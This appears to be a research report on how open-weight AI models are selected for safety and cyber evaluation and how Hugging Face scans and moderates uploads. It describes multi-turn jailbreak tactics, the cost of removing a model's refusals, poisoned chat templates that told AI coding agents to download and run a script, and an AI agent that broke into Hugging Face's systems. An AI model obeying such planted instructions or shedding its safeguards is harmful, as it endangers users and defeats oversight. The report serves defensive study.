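GLM-5.3 received at least six evaluations within 66 days of the release of its weights. CAISI published the first on 17 September, 23 days after the release. Fasano and colleagues note in their report for Anthropic, published twelve days later, that CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Epoch AI followed with two reports in October. On the day of the second, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) covered an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best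 performance the firm had recorded from an open model. The Japanese institute published its findings the next day. It concluded that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, 日本時事新聞 reports.

Some of this repetition is useful, because Anthropic's findings about a competitor are easier to trust when two governments and an outside security firm also find strong hacking ability. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's report, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, did so in 56. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. On another set of 100 tasks, in which the model had to take control of a program's execution, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%, Mythos Preview on 6%, and the earlier GLM-5.2 on none.

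An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a copy of a popular browser, and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. The experiment added evidence that a seventh run of ExploitBench would not have, because benchmarks based on known flaws can't establish whether a model will find and combine unknown ones.

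But each additional report on GLM-5.3 also uses expert time that could go to a model nobody has examined. The evaluators have no obvious reason to coordinate. A government institute needs its own evidence to advise ministers, and a security firm may want to publish on the model its clients are asking about. GLM-5.3 can be a sensible choice for each of them, even if together they produce six reports on one checkpoint.

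Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests on a copy of Kimi K3 that the firm hosted itself. They ranged from short technical exercises to an open-ended search for flaws in real software. The model was particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack, often by adapting public techniques. AISI later tested its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and models of this size need a lot of hardware to run, so evaluators who keep up with the most capable open models take on the ones that are most expensive to test.

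### Cisco's eight well-known names

By contrast, Chang and colleagues at Cisco took one model from each of eight developers. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek V3.1, Google's Gemma 3 1B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4, Mistral Large 2, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.5-Air, from the company now known outside China as Z.ai. Four of the developers are American, three are Chinese and one is French, so the selection doesn't suggest a particular interest in China. It doesn't follow capability either, since Gemma 3 1B is a tiny model and Mistral Large 2 was sixteen months old.

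Cisco does not explain its selection. It seems to have tried to include developers that a corporate customer would recognise, which is a different kind of popularity from the one hubs record. For example, it tested a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters rather than one of the much smaller versions that people download so often.

Cisco first sent each model 1,024 separate harmful or manipulative prompts. It then used an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to attack each one in longer conversations, usually of five to ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo could change its approach after a refusal, for instance by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces or presenting it as part of a role-play. It also judged whether the attacks had worked, and Cisco acknowledges that a language model acting as judge counts some failed attacks as successes and some successful ones as failures.

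On average, 13% of single-prompt attacks succeeded, compared with 64% of attacks spread over a conversation. The conversational attacks succeeded 93% of the time against Mistral Large 2 and 26% of the time against Gemma 3 1B. Cisco describes them as two to ten times as successful as single prompts, but the range in its table is 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4. Even with this correction, the results show that testing a model with only single prompts can make it look much safer than it is.

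Chang and colleagues attribute Gemma's good result to Google's emphasis on safety. This explanation is less convincing, because they compared a model with about 1 billion parameters to others with up to hundreds of billions. A model that small may lose track of a long conversation before the attack succeeds. On single prompts Gemma did worse than Phi-4, gpt-oss-20b, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-32B, which is odd if Google's safety training caused the good result. Cisco's choice of such a small checkpoint may have affected the ranking more than Google's safety policy did. Testing several sizes of Gemma would help settle the question, and Chang and colleagues recommend comparing models of different sizes from the same family.

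Chang and colleagues say they wanted to find weaknesses that might affect later fine-tuning and deployment, but they tested none of the fine-tuned versions that others had already made from these eight models. They also recommend commercial AI security products of the kind Cisco sells. Cisco therefore has a reason to emphasise weaknesses, but no obvious reason to prefer one open model over another.

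### Which copy the evaluators run

After picking a model, an evaluator still has to pick a checkpoint. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on servers it controlled. It chose the FP8 version, which stores each weight in 8 bits, over the uncompressed 16-bit version because Z.ai itself seemed to serve the FP8 version to users. Actual use therefore affected this choice, though only between two forms of the same model.

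CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test to check that compression had not significantly damaged the model. This shows little about whether compression affected refusals, because CAISI tested those only in the FP8 copy.

CAISI states that every model it tested for the report, including GLM-5.2, still had its trained refusals. For the capability tests, it turned off the external filters on closed American models so that blocked requests would not hide what the models could do. GLM-5.2 had no such filters.

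CAISI first tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, sent both unaltered and with the most effective of 30 publicly available jailbreaks. The model refused most of the requests in both cases, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI also gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a working attack but don't state a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 could take up to 300 turns on each task and never refused. An attacker could presumably get a lot of help by leaving out the motive.

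CAISI regards its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse, because it tested only prompts, not changes to the weights. If 10% of harmful requests get through in such a test, an attacker who edits the weights first can expect at least that many to get through, and possibly nearly all. GLM-5.2 resists jailbreaks well compared with other Chinese open models, but this should reassure people mainly about users who don't modify it.

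GLM-5.2 did not refuse the ExploitBench tasks, so refusals probably hid little of its hacking ability. They may have hidden more of its ability in biology. CAISI's biology tests counted refusals but did not measure how the model would respond without them.

Anthropic appears to have gone further with GLM-5.3. Vonk reports that removing the model's safeguards costs about $1,200. Such a specific figure suggests that Anthropic removed them itself, though it could be an estimate. Only the first person has to pay, since others can download the result. An uncensored copy made in a laboratory shows what skilled people can do, which may be more or less than the typical uploader achieves.

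Few developers evaluate their open models with this kind of modification in mind, judging by a review from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined how 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 had been evaluated. They argue that existing evaluations, largely designed for models that stay on a company's servers, fail to account for the additional risks of releasing weights. They propose four standards, PE1 to PE4, for what they call proportional evaluation.

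Only one of the 37 families met all four standards, and most met none, which leaves at most 17 that met some but not all. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a plausible guess for the one that met all four, because the company fine-tuned it as an attacker might and tested the result. Paskov and colleagues counted whole families, so a family could meet every standard even if nobody had tested the copies that other people made from it.

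## Benchmarks, leaderboards and research papers: which models appear in them

Academic researchers test far more models at once than government institutes do, but most of those models come from a handful of developers. Researchers seldom test derivatives, and when they do, it is usually because their research question requires one or a company already hosts it.

Most academic safety testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method that anyone can apply to a new model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, and *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195. Solanke's catalogue lists each benchmark's tasks, languages, licence and metrics, but not the models its makers tested, so finding those requires reading each benchmark's paper.

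### Six rosters

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) ran 192 models through eight existing benchmarks. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models as the controller of a simulated hospital robot. *UniSAFE* (2026) covers models that work with both text and images. *aiXamine* (2025) and its successor *aiXamine* (2026) describe a public leaderboard for model safety, and *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tests whether models take account of who is asking. These six are a small, non-random sample of the roughly 200 safety benchmarks.

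| Work | Models tested | Families or developers | Community derivatives | Stated selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 192 | 36 developers | 3 from hobbyists, 5 from Nous Research | Open families of all sizes plus closed models, all available through OpenRouter |
| Nakao and Takemoto | 72, of which 46 open | Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi, DeepSeek, GPT, Claude, Gemini | 14 medical fine-tunes | A broad range of families, sizes, release dates and types of development |
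| *UniSAFE* | 14, of which 12 open | Gemini, GPT-5, Qwen, Janus-Pro, BAGEL and others | None apparent | Leading closed models and recent open ones |
| *aiXamine* (2026) | Closed, open and distilled groups | GPT, Grok, DeepSeek, Phi, Gemma, Qwen and others | Distilled models only | "Selected families" |
| *aiXamine* (2025) | Closed, open and distilled groups | ChatGPT, Llama and others | Distilled models only | Grouped by type of access |
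| *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* | Closed, open and fine-tuned groups | GPT, Claude and others | A fine-tuned group | "Various popular" models |

A distilled model is one that a developer trained on the output of a stronger model.

These rules are loose enough that two researchers could follow the same one and get different lists. Only one rule mentions popularity, but the same names keep appearing. Even in the longest list, five developers (Alibaba, Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Z.ai) account for 100 of the 192 models.

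That roster includes three models by hobbyists (MythoMax, Lunaris and Rocinante) and five Hermes models from the company Nous Research. Four more have names that indicate one company built them on another's model, as DeepSeek did when it distilled its R1 into Llama 70B. At least 12 of the 192 models are therefore derivatives. None of the 192 has a name that indicates its refusals were removed.

The choice of models also affects the main results. Nakao and Takemoto put each model in control of a robot in a patient's room and gave it 270 harmful orders, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or blocking a nurse's way to a patient. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each response broke at least one of the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The median violation rate was 72.8% for open-weight models and 23.7% for proprietary ones.

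Part of this gap comes from which models were tested. Some open models had as few as 0.6 billion parameters, and small or old models did worse. In Nakao and Takemoto's regression, an open model of average size and age had a violation rate of about 69%. For one that was a standard deviation larger and a standard deviation newer, the rate would be about 46%, still nearly twice the proprietary median. So the gap is probably real, but it would have looked much smaller if the open models had all been large and recent.

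*aiXamine* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of open models. In its tests, the open models with the strongest safety alignment, including Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 4, matched or beat the proprietary models. The two results don't contradict each other, because *aiXamine*'s questions are about text, not robots. But someone who read only one of these papers could get the wrong idea of how open models compare with proprietary ones in general.

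The 14 medical fine-tunes are the largest group of derivatives with a known count in the table. Nakao and Takemoto included them to compare each one with its parent. The medical version had a lower violation rate than its parent in seven of the 14 pairs. The UltraMedical models did better than their parents, while OpenBioLLM and Meditron3 did worse. A hospital that relied on the parent's test results would not have known whether its own model was more or less safe than the parent.

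### Why the same families keep appearing

The best evidence on researchers' habits is *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It reviews more than 500 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mention one of eight families of open models. To qualify, a family normally needed a model among Hugging Face's 100 most downloaded and at least four appearances on the site's Open LLM Leaderboard. Miller and colleagues relaxed these rules for two Qwen families to represent China better.

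They also left out every derivative, so their study can't show how often researchers use derivatives. But the study is itself an example of researchers choosing models by downloads and leaderboard presence.

Downloads predict research use only loosely among the eight families. GPT-2 ranked first in both downloads and papers, with 1,163 papers that named it in the title or abstract and had at least two citations. Llama 2 ranked only 75th in downloads but had 522 papers, while the first Qwen family ranked 15th and had 35. Age can't explain this difference, since Meta released Llama 2 only two months before Alibaba released Qwen.

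A more likely explanation is that researchers want to compare their results with earlier papers. Once several papers have used Llama 2, other researchers have a reason to use it too. That reason is stronger for safety benchmarks because their scores are hard to compare directly. Solanke found that a label such as "safety score" can refer to quite different measurements in different benchmarks. A score of 70% on a new benchmark means little by itself, but it is easier to interpret if the paper also reports a familiar model's score.

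Hardware also affects which models researchers choose. Most of the models that Miller and colleagues looked at have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so they can run on one graphics processor or a small cluster. Universities took part in 87% of the papers that needed access to weights, and many university groups have little computing power, which pushes them towards medium-sized models rather than the huge ones that government institutes often test.

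Academics also often create derivatives. About two-thirds of the papers that needed weights involved fine-tuning, and researchers often publish the resulting models. This adds to the number of derivatives that nobody tests for safety, even though the researchers' own papers mostly name the parent models.

Models are much easier to test when a service already hosts them, because researchers otherwise have to download and run them themselves. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed up to a million answers, from 192 models and 5,255 questions, and collected them all through OpenRouter. Their list included the three hobbyist models because OpenRouter offers them, presumably in response to customer demand. Very few derivatives are popular enough to get into a safety study this way.

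Testing hosted models has a drawback: the company that serves a model can change it without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated part of their test after two months and found that one hosted model's scores had changed on 33.6% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, when they would have expected about 2% from chance. The host may have switched to a compressed copy or altered some other setting, and readers of the first results would have no way of knowing.

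Reviewers' expectations probably also influence which models papers test. A reviewer might well ask why a paper tested fifty obscure merges but left out Llama and Qwen. This is a guess based on how peer review usually works, and Miller and colleagues did not study it.

### Ten questions instead of a thousand

Safety benchmarks are often much longer than they need to be. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at AISI, showed this with item response theory, a set of methods that examiners developed for tests of people. It gives each model an ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability that a model answers a question safely is then

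P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When a model's ability equals the question's difficulty, its probability of answering correctly, P, is 50%. A question with high discrimination, a, separates models sharply around that point. The amount a tester learns from a question is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the outcome is most uncertain. If a is 1, a question at the model's level provides 0.25 units of information, while one three units easier provides only 0.045 because the model will almost certainly pass it.

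In an adaptive test, a program picks the most informative question based on its current estimate of the model's ability, then updates that estimate after each answer. About ten questions chosen this way were enough to estimate scores on three benchmarks, including HarmBench (296 questions) and OR-Bench-Hard (1,318 questions). This cuts the number of questions by 97% to 99%. The resulting rankings correlated with those from the full tests at 0.92 to 0.94.

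The method helps most when the test is very short. With 50 questions, random selection estimated the score at least as well as the method did on five of the eight benchmarks. Even so, shorter tests make it practical to screen many more models than researchers do now.

Testers could save more by dropping benchmarks that overlap. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both measure how strictly a model refuses harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two correlated at 0.89. A laboratory that has already run HarmBench on the usual models would probably learn more by running it on another hundred models than by adding SORRY-Bench. It should be careful about averaging different benchmarks, however. OR-Bench-Hard scores models higher for answering harmless requests that look dangerous, so models that do well on HarmBench tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, and an average of the two hides the difference.

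Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked their short tests on models they had not used to choose the questions. But these models came from the same roster, which has few derivatives, so the tests may not work as well on modified copies. Ten questions should be enough to spot a model that has lost nearly all its refusals, but they could more easily miss one that has lost them on just one subject. A short test also can't be better than the benchmark it imitates, and Yu and colleagues found that 81% of safety benchmarks cover only risks that their makers had defined in advance.

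### Leaderboards that take community models

A leaderboard can cover many more models than a paper if it lets people submit their own. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard did this from 2023 to 2025. Hugging Face says it evaluated more than 11,000 models, including thousands submitted by the community. The total was nearly 60 times as many as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, but still well under 1% of the models on the site.

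The leaderboard measured capability, not safety. In March 2025, burtenshaw wrote on Hugging Face that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended several replacements, starting with Chatbot Arena.

No safety leaderboard seems to have included community models on close to this scale. *aiXamine* covers model families that its operators selected. *Libra-Leaderboard* (2024) ranks models on both safety and capability. It uses a fresh sample of questions in each round and publishes the old ones afterwards, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test but does not bring in little-known models.

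The Uncensored General Intelligence (UGI) leaderboard does take requests for such models, though its users want fewer refusals. The leaderboard, run by a Hugging Face user called DontPlanToEnd, had about 1,810 likes by mid-2026. In August 2025, Disya asked in *Eval requests* for a test of Disya's own merge of Qwen2.5, apparently intended for role-play. In *Eval Request*, narpas nominated another user's 70-billion-parameter Llama derivative. A more recent request was for a copy of Google's Gemma 4 labelled "OBLITERATED v3". Safety evaluators would be unlikely to pick any of these three models.

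UGI resembles a safeguard evaluation, except that its users treat a refusal as a fault. In *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, the operator planned to measure each model's willingness to answer both with no special instructions and after telling it to be uncensored. A safety evaluator could use the same comparison to check whether a derivative never refuses or stops refusing only when told to be uncensored.

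The operator also mentioned prompting the models by hand and called an automated system "long overdue". One volunteer can test only a small part of what hobbyists upload, and people who request tests often have their own model to promote. But the list of requests is public, so a safety institute could use it to see which derivatives matter to people looking for uncensored models.

### Unequal exposure on Arena

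Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The rankings reflect what people like, so they are a poor guide to safety. But a high ranking brings publicity, which can help a model get onto evaluators' shortlists. The site, then called LMArena, said it decided which models to include by following its community's interest, and that it released "the best models" (LMArena, 2025).

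*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 243 models and about 2 million of these contests, and concluded that Arena favoured a few large companies. Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Another 41 models, which the paper classes as fully open-source, received 8.9%. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while no model from Reka, a small developer, took part in more than 3.3%. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena.

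In its reply, Arena disputed a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the total, and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The 8.8% figure leaves out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. When they are included, Singh and colleagues' own numbers add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

The comparison between two companies and 83 models also exaggerates the disadvantage of open-weight models, which made up 34% of the 243 models and received 29.7% of the data. If the remaining 119 models were all proprietary, the average proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight one and 2.4 times as much as the average fully open-source one. Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. This is reasonable for a site that depends on volunteers, but it gives the most attention to models that are already successful.

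A company's size seems to matter more than its openness. Meta, which publishes its models' weights, privately tested 27 versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4. A developer that tests many versions can publish the one that scores best. Arena replied that any developer may test several versions if there is capacity, and that 50 such tests would add only about 11 points to a score, an advantage that disappears as new votes come in. The blogger Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response had avoided the main problem, that companies can quietly discard scores they don't like.

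Open models also disappear from Arena somewhat more often than proprietary ones. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests without announcement. They put the retirement rate at 87.8% for open-weight models, 89% for fully open-source ones and 80% for proprietary ones. They also state that open models make up 64% of those retired without announcement, but their retirement rates imply a share closer to 53%. Arena has promised to mark retired models clearly.

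A retired model's score is based on the questions people asked while it was active, and the mix of questions changes over time. Prompts in Russian, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was retired early might rank higher or lower on today's questions, but it no longer gets the votes that would change its position.

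## Hosting-site records: what is scanned, reviewed and removed

Hugging Face can check far more models than any institute or leaderboard, because every upload passes through its servers. It scans model files regardless of the models' popularity. It appears not to routinely check how models behave, so a harmful model can stay on the site until a user, journalist or researcher notices it.

### Automatic scans of every file

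According to Hugging Face's user guide *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file in a repository for malware, and each saved change triggers a scan. If a file is found unsafe, the site warns visitors and advises the owner to remove it, so flagged files can stay online.

Other scanners look for code hidden in the weights. PickleScan, which Hugging Face built with Microsoft, examines files in the pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and an attacker can add instructions that run other programs. Newer formats such as Safetensors hold only data, but pickle remains common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the format in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026, including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

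Three security companies supply Hugging Face with further scans: Protect AI since October 2024, JFrog since March 2025 and VirusTotal since October 2025 (VirusTotal, 2025). By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. Some 44,000 repositories account for nearly all downloads from Hugging Face, so most of the repositories Protect AI scanned must be little used.

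Protect AI reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious items in 51,700 models, nearly 4% of the repositories it had scanned, but it treats any code that could run on the user's computer as a risk, whatever its purpose. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, its guide to the JFrog scans, notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

### False alarms and missed threats

JFrog (2025) examined all the models that Hugging Face had marked unsafe because of pickle scans and concluded that more than 96% of the warnings were false alarms. Many came from a single Python function, getattr, which fetches part of a program by name. Attackers use it, but so do ordinary image-recognition models. JFrog was promoting its own scanner, but Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern. Of the 8,859 pickle files with scan results in the popular repositories they studied, Hugging Face had marked 21 as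 unsafe, and all 21 were harmless.

A fairly accurate scanner can still produce mostly false alarms, because malicious files are rare. Suppose one pickle file in 10,000 is malicious, and a scanner catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 0.24% of harmless files. That false alarm rate is roughly 21 out of 8,859. In a million files, the scanner would catch 95 of the 100 malicious ones and raise about 2,400 false alarms, so about 96% of its warnings would be wrong, and users may learn to ignore them. JFrog also counted more than 28,000 models with the milder label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month.

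The 95% in this example is close to PickleScan's actual record. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports that PickleScan missed 5 of 84 supposedly malicious files, one of which turned out to contain no attack, and wrongly flagged 16 of 252 harmless files. The scanner proposed in the paper, which judges files by what they do when they run, raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the 84.

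Some files get no useful scan. Qin and colleagues identified 9,544 pickle files on Hugging Face, and 685 of them had no valid pickle-scan result, including one from IBM with 2.6 million downloads a month. They inspected all 685 and found nothing malicious. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a test with two malicious files in a format called Skops. None of the site's scanners supported the format, but Hugging Face labelled both files "Safe".

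Real attackers have got past the scanners too. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious pickle files on the site that could give an attacker remote control of a computer. CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of software attacks, records that Hugging Face removed the files within 24 hours of hearing about them. PickleScan's developers then improved how it handles broken pickle files, which can run malicious code despite being broken.

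### Malware at the top of the trending list

In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter topped Hugging Face's list of trending repositories. It gained about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied the model card almost word for word, but included instructions to run a file that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers.

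HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered the malware, concluded that the repository's popularity was almost certainly fake. Its *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two patterns typical of automatic generation, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found that another account had uploaded six repositories with nearly identical malicious code two weeks earlier. They included supposed copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro and an uncensored Gemma.

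The fake was first on the trending list that day, so an evaluator who worked down the list would have started with malware. A minimum download count would not have excluded it either, since it had over 200,000 downloads and most models have fewer than 200.

Other attackers have used the name of a well-known model. In *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, halaali198 (2026) described a repository that contained no model, only a 10-kilobyte file that gave an attacker control of the user's computer. The repository was downloaded 108 times in three days, and every scanner had either reported no issue or not yet examined it. In October, Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported a much larger wave of fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency for the attackers. One of the most popular fakes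 also contained no model.

Attackers also target people looking for models without refusals. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious ones. All five had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, and together they had 2,428 downloads. They used GGUF, a format that users generally consider safer than pickle. The attackers had altered the chat template, a short script inside the file that formats each prompt before it reaches the model.

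ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains how the attacks worked. Two of the files had a Windows program hidden after the weights, and the altered template made the model begin every answer with a command to run it. The templates in the other three contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". The harm in those three came from the model's instructions to an agent, so a scanner that looked only for code that runs on loading could easily miss it. Dobler's *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had blocked all five by 29 November.

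Outsiders discovered the malware in most, and perhaps all, of these cases. The uploads that Hugging Face's scanners catch rarely make the news, so this doesn't establish that the scanners usually fail. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent used a malicious dataset to break into part of Hugging Face's own systems, though the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agent tampered with public models.

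### Who checks how a model behaves?

Hugging Face's content policy bans content designed to damage computer systems or gain unauthorised access to them. It also bans attempts to generate malicious code, according to the copy in *Hugging Face Content Policy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms of service. ConductAtlas adds that people must take steps to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and users can complain about its decisions.

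Enforcement often starts when a user flags a model and explains the problem. Hugging Face says it considers potential harm case by case. If users flag a model as high risk, it may make the model less visible, ask the owner to make it private or put it behind an access gate. A gate requires people to accept conditions before they download the model, but Longpre and colleagues note that this often means only sharing a username and email address with the model's author. That may put off casual users, but it doesn't protect anyone if the author made the model for criminals, because the author is the one who receives the users' details.

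Popular uploads do not seem to get much closer scrutiny than others. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the watchdog AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) looked at Spaces, small applications that let visitors run a model in their browser. They collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and used a language model to review the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these had code to check the output for harmful content, and none checked users' requests or uploaded pictures.

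Bouchaud and Semenzin also asked the models behind leading image-editing Spaces to undress an AI-generated person, and seven of nine did. To find out what people use these tools for, they set up their own Spaces, which recorded requests but never produced an image. Of the 1,081 requests users made in a week, 73% were sexual, and most of those were to undress or sexualise someone in a picture. About 7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor.

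Margaret Hassan (2026), the ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face two days after the report came out to ask what review the company carried out before a hosted tool became public. Hassan also mentioned that Hugging Face had reportedly said it was not technically able to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. That may well be true of 1.5 million Spaces written by different people, but it is a weaker reason not to check the few hundred most popular.

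### One hacking model removed, others left up

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", about 0.2% of its models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for the news site Transformer, compared what Hugging Face had removed with what it had left up.

In early October Hugging Face removed a derivative of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same person's other abliterated copy of GLM-5.3 stayed online behind an access gate, with a claim that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Some models stayed up even though they advertised the same forbidden purpose. One uploader described a GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed that it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's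 questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

The policy depends on what a model was designed for, which is easiest to judge from its name and description. An uploader could therefore get around the policy by giving the same weights a less explicit name. But the name and description can't fully explain the removal, because other models with equally blunt descriptions were not removed. Most likely, someone drew the moderators' attention to that model.

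Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process turns a model into nothing more than "an answering machine". According to a summary of the investigation, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), Weidmann says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that such models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. A company testing its own network needs to know whether an attack works, and a model that refuses to write one is little use for this.

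Woodward still thinks that giving these models to everyone creates obvious risks. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, argues that the benefits don't justify the risk, since nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research abliteration is based on, would like a compromise that lets people customise models without removing nearly all restrictions.

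Weidmann's argument is a reasonable defence of uncensored models in general, but it is much less convincing for a model that its maker advertises as a source of ransomware. The policy seems to forbid such a model even though it may also have lawful uses. A hub could remove models like this and still host other uncensored models.

Stokel-Walker thinks Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face makes the site's enforcement of the policy an even bigger issue. It is not yet clear whether the purchase will change what the site removes. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, so it benefits if the site is large and active, but it also has more to lose than a start-up if the site's contents anger Congress.

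### Deepfake tools and the other hubs

Hugging Face's rules on sexual images are clearer than its rules on hacking, but it has not enforced them consistently. Its policy forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent". In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described a user who hosted more than a dozen adapters for making fake nude images of political figures, including members of Congress. The file names showed which pornographic image model the adapters were for, so moderators could have suspected a violation without running them.

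Transformer and 404 Media, another news site, had found hundreds of similar tools a year earlier. Hugging Face removed some of them, but most of the users Transformer had identified still appeared to have accounts. In an older dispute over political content, also about consistency, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company had removed models that imitated the Chinese president singing but still hosted similar ones of Joe Biden.

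Civitai was once the main source of image models for deepfakes. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 such models, mostly on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai later banned models of real people. Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

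In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hubs for image models whose descriptions advertised a service that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts, and found 23,947. About three-quarters offered sexual content, which some hubs allow, so the totals include models that broke none of their host site's rules. The table gives the results for four of the hubs. CivArchive indexes models from other sites.

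| Hub | Models found | Average downloads per model | Published content rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai | 10,678 | 1,549 | Yes |
| CivArchive | 8,318 | 23,023 | No |
| Hugging Face | 621 | 699 | Yes |
| ModelScope | 20 | 581 | Yes |

ModelScope's low total may be partly due to its rules, which restrict every type of sexual content that Wang and colleagues distinguish. Their search terms, such as "NSFW" and "nudify", may also have worked less well on a Chinese site. But some developers seem to expect strict screening on other platforms. Four of them put 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases in their model cards so that strictly moderated sites might remove any copies uploaded there.

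Keyword screening is easy to evade. Wang and colleagues found 66 models whose names disguised a sensitive word, for example by replacing a letter with a number. A model removed from one hub may also remain available on another. CivArchive still offered access to 997 models that Civitai had banned, and Faisal reports that one of the five malicious "uncensored" models was still available from Ollama's registry after Hugging Face had disabled the originals.

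### What model cards disclose

If moderators rely on descriptions and user reports, they will have the least information about models whose cards are short or missing. Wu, Yang and colleagues compared the cards of 66,909 Hugging Face models in *Learning From the Best* (2026). Cards for the 10% of models with the most downloads had a median length of 451 words, compared with 234 for the bottom 80%. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and links to research papers.

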